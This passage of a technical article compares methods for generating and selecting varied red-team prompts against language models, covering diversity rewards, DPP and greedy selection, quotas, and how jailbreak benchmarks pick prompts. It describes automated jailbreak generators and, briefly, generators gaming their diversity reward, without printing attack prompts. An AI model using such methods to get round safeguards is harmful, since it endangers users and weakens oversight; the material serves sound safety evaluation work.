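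It reached 27.63% more combinations than the best earlier methods, and its combined score for harmfulness and coverage was 25.97% higher. These are relative gains, and neither measure can detect failures outside the grid.

Rainbow Teaming also relies on a fixed grid, and its results suggest that many effective prompts can lie outside one. After a target had learned to refuse Rainbow Teaming's prompts, 83% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still succeeded. Separately, Rainbow Teaming's own prompts rarely worked on targets trained to refuse similar topics or styles, and Kwon and colleagues attribute this second result to the fixed grid.

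### Rewarding the volume of a group

A determinant can enter training directly. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, call their method Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). For each request, the model writes a group of k responses, and an embedding model turns each one into a vector of length 1. The dot products of these vectors form a k by k matrix L, whose determinant is the squared volume that the responses span. Training then maximises the average of

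(sum of the k quality rewards) + α log det(L) − β × (distance from the original model),

where α sets the weight of diversity and the last term is the usual KL penalty.

If two responses are identical, det(L) is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a single repeat would overwhelm every other reward. Chen and colleagues therefore replace det(L) with det(L + I). The table shows the effect for a group of two, along with a weaker version that adds 0.1I instead.

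| Similarity of the two responses | log det(L) | log det(L + 0.1 I) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.04 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | −2.33 | −1.18 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | −3.92 | −1.47 | 1.11 |
| 1 | −∞ | −1.56 | 1.10 |

Adding the full identity matrix makes the reward safe but weak. The reward is only 0.29 higher for two unrelated responses than for two identical ones, and it is barely higher for a paraphrase than for an exact copy. Adding a tenth of the identity matrix instead raises the difference between unrelated and identical responses to 1.75.

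Chen and colleagues credit each response individually. They divide det(L + I) for the whole group by the same determinant computed without that response, then take the logarithm. A response unrelated to the rest gets 0.69, while an exact copy of one otherwise unrelated response gets 0.41. Crediting responses individually also reduces the noise in training without biasing it.

They tested DQO on ordinary language tasks. The table gives their results for school mathematics problems, where variety is the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten responses.

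| Training method | Distinct four-word sequences | Solved in one try | Solved within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 32% | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 38% | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO, α = 1, full I | 42% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, α = 1, 0.1 I | 79% | 73.3% | 93.9% |
| DQO, α = 2, 0.1 I | 88% | 63.5% | 91.3% |

The standard version of DQO did slightly worse than the entropy bonus at solving problems. It did better on a set of general instructions, with an average quality score of 5.92, compared with 5.65 for training on quality alone and 4.71 with the entropy bonus. When diversity gets too much weight, as in the last row of the table, the responses vary more but the model solves far fewer problems on the first try.

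A smaller experiment compared the determinant with mean pairwise distance by asking models to recommend a city to visit, 100 times each. A model trained on quality alone kept naming the same city. With a reward for mean distance, the model mostly named two cities, and with a reward for the determinant, it gave the most varied answers. Mean distance can be high even when responses fall into a few clusters, as in the earlier example of points in four piles. For instance, four responses that give two unrelated ideas twice each have a mean distance of 0.67, the same as four different ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.33. The determinant is 0 for the first group and 0.59 for the second.

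DQO changes which prompts the generator writes, while a k-DPP only chooses among existing prompts, so neither replaces the other. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal model under their original objective would write whole groups with probability proportional to a determinant, much as a DPP selects sets. But a language model normally writes the responses in a group independently, so it can't adjust one response to differ from the others and can only spread its output more evenly. A model with ten equally likely ideas would still repeat an idea in about half of all groups of four responses, and a selector would have to remove the repeats.

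The volume also measures variety only among responses to the same request. A generator could earn the full reward by using the same four templates for every harmful behaviour, so a team should measure variety across requests as well.

Chen and colleagues used a model that gives graded quality scores, after finding that models exploited the objective when the quality reward was simply right or wrong. In red teaming, a judge's yes-or-no verdict may cause the same problem, which is a reason to use the judge's stated probability of failure instead.

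### When a diversity reward makes things worse

Padmakumar and colleagues added a diversity term to the generator's training and got opposite results in two settings. When the generator trained for one pass through the data against Qwen3-8B, its success rate fell slightly on the kinds of failure in its training data but rose on kinds it hadn't seen, and its successful prompts were more varied than the untrained model's. When it trained for three passes against Gemma-3-12b-it, the combination that had worked best without the diversity term, training collapsed and very few prompts succeeded.

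Each result comes from a single run, and the two settings differed in the target, the judge and the length of training, so the cause of the collapse is unknown. The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight and didn't have the resources to try other weights. A team adding such a term should start with a small weight and keep the checkpoints from before the change.

The term also had a loophole, because it rewarded each prompt for differing from a fixed set that the untrained model had written. A generator that repeated one idea could get the full bonus if that idea was far enough from the fixed set. Comparing new prompts with one another, or with a growing record of past prompts, avoids this.

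Even without that loophole, a generator can score well on a distance measure through variation that doesn't matter. Ding and colleagues examined CALM, a method that rewards distance between sentences and unusual word choices. Its prompts were far apart as sentences but were repeatedly about the same subject. The table gives the results against GPT-4o. Both distances in it compare each successful prompt with its nearest neighbours.

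| Training method | Attack success rate | Sentence distance | Topic distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 38% | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| CALM | 83% | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| RedTopic | 24% | 0.52 | 0.139 |

CALM's prompts look nearly as varied as those of RedTopic, the researchers' own method, when measured by sentence distance, but they are less varied by topic distance than those of the generator with no diversity reward. RedTopic's high score on topic distance is partly a result of being trained on that measure. However, its successful prompts were also spread more evenly over a standard list of harm categories than those of the other methods that start without a list of topics.

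RedTopic combines success and topic diversity through a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either value is low. A prompt with 0.9 for success and 0.01 for diversity scores 0.02, while one with 0.24 and 0.14 scores 0.18. The generator therefore can't make up for neglecting one reward by earning more of an easier one, but this also contributes to the low success rate in the table. When the researchers simply added a topic reward to CALM, its topic distance rose from 0.011 to 0.036 and its success rate fell from 83% to 52%.

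To compare methods, Ding and colleagues multiply the success rate by the topic distance. The product can hide large differences between methods. One variant of RedTopic succeeded 62% of the time with little topic variety and scored 1.72 per hundred attempts. Another succeeded only 7% of the time with ten times the variety and scored 1.89. A report should therefore give the success rate and the topic distance separately.

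### How OpenAI states and tests the goal

Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, OpenAI's generator, in July 2026. They list diversity as one of three goals, along with generalising to new situations and obeying the limits on what a realistic attacker could do. They write that a strong generator "should not collapse to a single style of attack", even when the goal and the setting stay the same. They want this variety because OpenAI uses the generator to train its models to resist attacks, and a varied generator can keep providing useful training without many specialised ones to supplement it.

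In early experiments with a single target, the generator often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many targets with different strengths encouraged the generator to search for each target's particular weaknesses. This resembles Active Attacks, except that the variety comes from several targets at once instead of successive versions of one.

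The researchers tested the effect by training an early version against nine frozen targets, then replaying the prompts that worked on one target against the other eight. The prompts often failed to transfer, which shows that the generator had learned different approaches for different targets. But a generator with only one approach for each target would give the same result. The researchers judged the prompts against a single target to be strongly diverse from their own reading, and they report no diversity score.

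A team with one target could get more direct evidence from a refusal test like the ones Yun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues used. The team would train a copy of the target to refuse half the kinds of prompt in the pool, then check whether the other kinds still succeed. If almost none do, the pool probably contains fewer separate weaknesses than its labels suggest, although a copy that has learned to refuse nearly everything would give the same result. Trying some harmless requests on the copy would show whether this had happened.

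## How DPP selection compares with simpler methods

A k-DPP spreads its probability over every possible set, and in a collapsed pool most of those sets contain near-copies. Several simpler methods choose a near-copy only when nothing different is left. The pool of 980, 10, 5 and 5 prompts, with a similarity of 0.95 inside each mode and 0 between modes, shows how they work.

### Removing near-copies

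The simplest method goes through the prompts in random order, as when counting distinct prompts, and keeps each one only if its similarity to every prompt already kept is below a cutoff. The team then draws its test set at random from those kept. On the four-mode pool, a cutoff of 0.90 leaves four prompts, one from each mode. A cutoff of 0.97 removes nothing, so the random draw is as lopsided as the pool.

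Keeping only one prompt per mode is risky because, if the prompts in a mode succeed half the time, the one kept has a 50% chance of failing and making the whole mode look harmless. A team looking for failures can keep the variant with the highest judge score, or keep several variants.

A graph-based method can keep more prompts than a random-order pass at the same cutoff. It represents each prompt as a point and joins two points when their similarity exceeds the cutoff. The prompts to keep are a maximum independent set, which is the largest group of points with no two joined. Suppose prompt B resembles both A and C, but A and C don't resemble each other. A random-order pass that processes B first keeps only B, while the maximum independent set keeps A and C. Programs often approximate the maximum, for example by repeatedly keeping the prompt with the fewest remaining neighbours and deleting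 those neighbours. The cutoff determines the size of the result, so a team that needs exactly 100 prompts has to adjust the cutoff or draw 100 from a larger result.

### Clusters with quotas

Clustering keeps all the prompts but limits how many places each group of similar prompts can take. The team gives each cluster a quota and draws at random within it. With four places and a quota of one, the four-mode pool yields one prompt from each mode. With 100 places and a quota of 25, the three small modes together supply only 20 prompts before they run out. If their unused places go to the largest mode, it supplies the other 80.

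This works only if the clusters match the modes. The k-means algorithm starts from a chosen number of centres and repeatedly moves each one to the middle of the prompts nearest to it. If it starts from four random prompts, all four come from the largest mode 92% of the time, and the algorithm can get stuck splitting that mode across several clusters. Starting from prompts that are far apart makes this less likely.

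### Farthest-first selection and greedy search

Farthest-first selection starts with any prompt and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest selected neighbour. In the four-mode pool, a prompt from a new mode is at a cosine distance of 1 and a near-copy is at 0.05, so four picks cover all four modes. *Coresets Before Score Sets* notes that this method keeps the largest distance from any prompt to its nearest selected one within a factor of two of the smallest possible.

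Greedy search instead adds, at each step, the prompt that increases the determinant most. It approximates the single most probable set, which is computationally intractable to find exactly. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2017) gives a fast algorithm for this search. For each prompt i, the algorithm stores the gain d_i², which is the factor by which adding that prompt would multiply the determinant, and a list c_i of how far the prompt extends in the directions already covered by the selected prompts.

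1. Set each d_i² to L_ii, which is the prompt's squared quality score, and start with every c_i empty.
2. Select the prompt j with the largest gain.
3. For every other prompt, compute e_i = (L_ji − c_j · c_i)/d_j, add e_i to the end of c_i, and subtract e_i² from d_i².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set is full or the largest gain is close to zero.

If all prompts have equal quality, every prompt in the four-mode pool starts with a gain of 1. After a pick from the largest mode, each remaining prompt in that mode has e_i = 0.95, so its gain falls to 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975. Prompts in the other modes still have a gain of 1, so the next three picks come from those modes.

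The algorithm needs no eigenvectors and takes about k²N steps to select k prompts from N, or 10^8 steps for 100 prompts out of 10,000. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it ran about 100 times faster than an older implementation of the same greedy search.

| Method | Chance that four picks cover all four modes | Prompts from the largest mode, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.0006% | 98 |
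| Exact k-DPP | 0.5% | 96 |
| Farthest-first | 100% | 95 |
| Quotas, with correct clusters | 100% | 80 |
| Greedy determinant | 100% | 80 |
| Near-copies removed, cutoff 0.90 | 100% | Only four prompts remain |
| Independent set, cutoff 0.90 | 100% | Only four prompts remain |

Farthest-first and greedy search choose differently after the fourth pick. Every remaining prompt is then 0.05 from its nearest selected neighbour, so farthest-first chooses among them at random. Greedy search gains 0.0975 from a second prompt in a mode but only 0.074 from a third, so it takes a second prompt from every mode before a third from any. It continues to pick evenly across the modes until the small ones run out of prompts.

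Greedy search covers the modes when k-DPP sampling fails to, because greedy search compares prompts one at a time. Suppose we are selecting two prompts and the first is from the largest mode. The sampler picks the second with probability proportional to its gain. The 979 near-copies of the first prompt have gains of 0.0975 each, or 95 in total, and the 20 other prompts have gains of 1 each, so the sampler picks a near-copy 83% of the time. Greedy search picks one of the 20 other prompts because it takes the largest single gain, regardless of how many prompts have smaller gains.

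Greedy search also keeps its advantage in less favourable conditions. If the modes have a similarity of 0.77 to one another, a new mode still has a gain of at least 0.30. Near-copies with higher quality scores are chosen over a new mode only when the ratio of the scores exceeds 3.2. In the lopsided pool of 10,000, with 100 places to fill and equal quality scores, greedy search selects at least 99 of the 100 different prompts, compared with about 15 for the k-DPP.

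The gains also indicate when the pool is running out of new ideas, which a k-DPP sample does not. In this example, the first four gains are each 1 and the fifth is 0.0975.

### The price of always choosing the most different prompt

The most different prompt in a pool is often a broken one. Suppose the four-mode pool also contains one garbled prompt that is unrelated to the rest. If all prompts have equal quality and five are selected, farthest-first and greedy search always include the garbled one. An exact k-DPP includes it 6% of the time, and random selection includes it 0.5% of the time.

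In real pools, greedy DPP search and farthest-first can both choose a garbled prompt over a new idea. If ordinary prompts have a similarity of 0.77 to one another and a garbled prompt has a similarity of only 0.3 to all of them, then after an ordinary first pick the garbled prompt has a gain of 0.91 and a new idea has a gain of 0.41. Both methods therefore select the garbled prompt second. Giving the garbled prompt a quality score of 0.3, when other prompts score 1, cuts its gain by a factor of 11, so greedy search then prefers the new idea. Farthest-first uses no quality scores, so the team has to remove garbled prompts before using it.

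The other disadvantage is that neither method gives usable inclusion probabilities for estimating a failure rate. If selection starts from a random prompt, every prompt has some chance of being selected, but in a pool of 10,000 many prompts might have little more than the 1 in 10,000 chance of being the starting prompt. Weights based on such small chances would make the estimate very noisy. Quotas don't have this problem, because a prompt in a cluster of n prompts with a quota of m has an m/n chance of being selected.

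### Exact sampling after near-copies are removed

A team can combine exact sampling with a limit on near-copies by keeping at most a fixed number of randomly chosen prompts from each mode, then drawing a k-DPP sample from what remains. The table shows the result for four places, with a similarity of 0.95 within each mode.

| Prompts kept per mode | Prompts left | k-DPP covers all four modes | Random selection covers all four |
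|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| At most 2 | 8 | 77% | 23% |
| At most 5 | 20 | 67% | 13% |
| At most 10 | 30 | 62% | 9% |
| At most 50 | 70 | 36% | 1.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.0006% |

Removing near-copies accounts for most of the improvement, but the k-DPP still helps when several variants of each idea remain. Its advantage shrinks when nearly all the remaining prompts will be selected. For example, keeping only five of the 9,900 variants in the lopsided pool leaves 105 prompts for 100 places. The k-DPP then selects about 97 of the 100 different prompts, compared with about 95 for random selection.

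A team can limit the number of prompts per mode only if it knows the modes, and if it does, a quota guarantees coverage with less work than a k-DPP. Clustering errors affect the k-DPP less. If the clustering splits one idea into two clusters, a quota reserves places for both, while the k-DPP still treats their prompts as near-copies.

Random removal also preserves the weights. If five of the 980 variants survive and the k-DPP then gives each survivor a one-in-five chance, each variant's overall chance of selection is 5/980 × 1/5, or 1 in 980. The probabilities aren't this simple for the random-order pass with a cutoff.

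### Tests against human judgement

Kulesza and Taskar compared k-DPPs with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a standard method for varying search results. MMR adds items one at a time, weighing each item's relevance against its similarity to the closest item already chosen. Kulesza and Taskar treated all the pictures in their test as equally relevant, so MMR was the same as farthest-first selection.

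The test used the picture questions described earlier, with 960 each for cars, cities and dogs. Five people answered each question, and the researchers kept only the questions on which at least four agreed, about half of the total. The k-DPP's choice was the picture that gave the larger determinant. The table shows how often each method's choice matched the majority's.

| Pictures | MMR, best kernel | k-DPP, best kernel | MMR, mixture of kernels | k-DPP, mixture of kernels |
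|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 56.0% | 58.0% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
| Cities | 56.5% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 61.3% |
| Dogs | 56.2% | 57.7% | 57.4% | 59.8% |

The determinant matched people's judgements slightly better for cars and dogs and about equally well for cities. Part of its lead with mixtures may come from training, because the mixture for MMR was harder to optimise. The experiment supports the determinant as a measure of diversity, and therefore supports using greedy search rather than farthest-first selection. It doesn't test exact sampling, because neither method drew a set at random.

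### Tests on ordinary prompts

DPP selection may improve only slightly on random selection when the pool hasn't collapsed. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) predicted whether a model's answer was correct, partly from the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a reference set. Choosing that set with Chen and colleagues' greedy algorithm worked only slightly better than choosing it uniformly at random, and they give no figure for the improvement. They kept the greedy method because they needed the embeddings anyway. Their questions came from standard datasets, which probably contain fewer near-copies than the output of a trained generator.

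*Coresets Before Score Sets* has the broadest comparison, with 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks and results for 18 language models. Each method chose between 70 and 200 prompts, and the researchers measured how closely the models' scores on those prompts matched their scores on the whole collection. The table gives the average relative error across five types of ability.

| Method | Error with 120 prompts | Error with 200 prompts |
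|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 17.9% | 17.4% |
| Farthest-first | 24.1% | 15.0% |
| Prompt nearest each k-means centre | 21.7% | 14.1% |
| Greedy determinant, centred embeddings | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| Greedy determinant, cosine similarity | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Facility location | 13.9% | 11.3% |

With 120 prompts, only facility location clearly beat random selection. The choice of kernel made a large difference to greedy search, which did far worse than random with cosine similarity, the easier default for a DPP. The researchers suggest that the weaker DPP versions relied heavily on a single benchmark. None of the DPP versions drew an exact sample.

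Facility location chooses a set that represents the whole pool by maximising the sum, over every prompt in the pool, of its similarity to the closest selected prompt. In the four-mode pool, a first pick from the largest mode adds 931, a pick from the mode of 10 adds 9.55, and a pick from each mode of 5 adds 4.8. Another near-copy of a selected prompt adds only 0.05. The first four picks therefore cover the modes in order of size, and an isolated garbled prompt, which adds 1, comes fifth.

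This makes the method safer against outliers but less suitable for finding rare ideas. If a new pick raises the best match for 1,000 variants from 0.95 to 0.97, it adds 20 to the total score, more than it could add by covering an entirely new mode of 10 prompts. The comparison favoured facility location in two ways. The main version of facility location treated prompts from different benchmarks as having no similarity, which encouraged it to cover every benchmark, although it still beat random selection without that rule. The experiment also measured how well the selected prompts matched an overall score, which is closer to estimating a failure rate than to finding new failures.

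*Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) tested independent sets on four benchmarks and 66 language models. Sets averaging 429 prompts ranked the models almost exactly as the full benchmarks did (rank correlation 0.992), and sets averaging 70 prompts had a correlation of 0.905. Four algorithms for finding the sets gave nearly identical results, so a simple heuristic that took under a second was as useful as an exact solver that took 30 to 120 seconds.

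The paper leaves it unclear whether those sets were varied. It aims to avoid redundant prompts, but it defines its graph by joining prompts whose distance is above a threshold, which, taken literally, would select prompts that resemble one another. Another sentence describes joining only highly similar prompts, and the reported set sizes fit either definition. The main results also include no comparison with random sets of the same size, so they are weak evidence for choosing this method.

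### How two safety benchmarks choose prompts

Published safety benchmarks have used success scores and quotas instead of DPPs. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) built a pool of test prompts from 200 harmful requests and chose 500 prompts from it. It scored each prompt by how many of four development models the prompt caused to fail, then tested the selections on ten other models.

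They compared four ways of choosing prompts: selecting at random, ranking by success alone, taking the most successful prompt for each request in turn, and taking one prompt per request before filling the remaining places by success.

| Selection method | Attack success rate | Requests with at least one success | Requests included in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 66.7% | 95% |
| Success only | 81.8% | 66.9% | 77.5% |
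| Best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 85.4% | 100% |
| One per request, then success | 80.3% | 81.0% | 100% |

In single-message tests, ranking by success raised the success rate by 29 percentage points but barely increased the number of requests with a success, because it filled many places with prompts for the same requests. Guaranteeing one prompt per request solved most of that problem and lowered the success rate by only 1.5 points. This is direct evidence for quotas on real red-team prompts, but it covers only variety across requests, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare any embedding-based method.

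The benchmark organisation MLCommons relies more on human reading. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 AI systems. They kept prompts that drew an unsafe answer from at least two systems and ranked them by how many systems answered safely. This favoured prompts that could cause harm but most systems handled well, which left room to measure how much an attack weakened the systems' safeguards.

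For each of 11 kinds of hazard, two reviewers then chose 24 prompts from the top 75, preferring short, direct and clearly written ones. This gave 264 prompts in total. The published procedure has no separate step for removing near-copies within a hazard, so avoiding them depends on the reviewers.

### DPPs in red teaming so far

DPPs have a short record in red teaming. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used one to diversify each batch of prompts sent to a target model. A statistical model predicted from past results which prompts would succeed, and the DPP step then greedily picked ten from the 200 leading candidates. One version of the whole method found more than three times as many failures as earlier methods within 20,000 queries, but that comparison doesn't isolate the DPP's contribution.

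DPPs have also served inside searches for attack prompts, as in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024).

Related fields use both greedy search and exact sampling. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* (2024) selects training data by searching for the most probable set. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) uses an exact sampler to choose the examples shown to a model that classifies harmful content.

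No published study appears to compare exact k-DPP sampling with these simpler methods on a pool of red-team prompts. More broadly, *RACC* (2026), which proposes a way to measure what safety tests cover, says that rigorous evaluation and prioritisation of test suites "remain largely overlooked". The case for exact sampling in red teaming therefore rests on its mathematical properties and on indirect evidence from other tasks.

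A team that has judge scores for the whole pool can run its own comparison with little extra work. It would apply each method to the same pool many times and count the kinds of failure in each selection. The failure labels should come from people or from a source other than the embedding used for selection, because labels based on that embedding would favour the methods that rely on it.

### Choosing a method by purpose

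Before comparing selection methods, a team has to decide what the tests are for. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies language models for code, separates the features that predict a failure from the strategy that uses them to rank or sample tests. The same judge scores can therefore serve several purposes, but each may need a different strategy. For instance, ranking tests by predicted failure helps find failures but badly inflates the estimated failure rate.

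| Purpose | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding many kinds of failure | Remove garbled prompts and limit near-copies, then use quotas or greedy search with moderate quality scores | New ideas get places before repeats, and nobody needs inclusion probabilities |
| Estimating the generator's failure rate | Draw uniformly at random from all valid prompts, or at random within each cluster with known probabilities | The estimate is unbiased and easy to check |
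| Getting a varied set and a failure rate from the same tests | Limit near-copies at random, then draw an exact k-DPP sample | The selection favours variety, and every prompt has a known chance of selection |
| Building a fixed regression suite, which a team reruns after each change to the model | Set a quota for each category and mode, choose prompts that fail reliably, have people read them, and then freeze the set | Every category stays covered, and results remain comparable between versions |
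| Drawing a new varied set for each release | Limit near-copies, then draw a new exact k-DPP sample each time | Developers can't tune the model to a known set |
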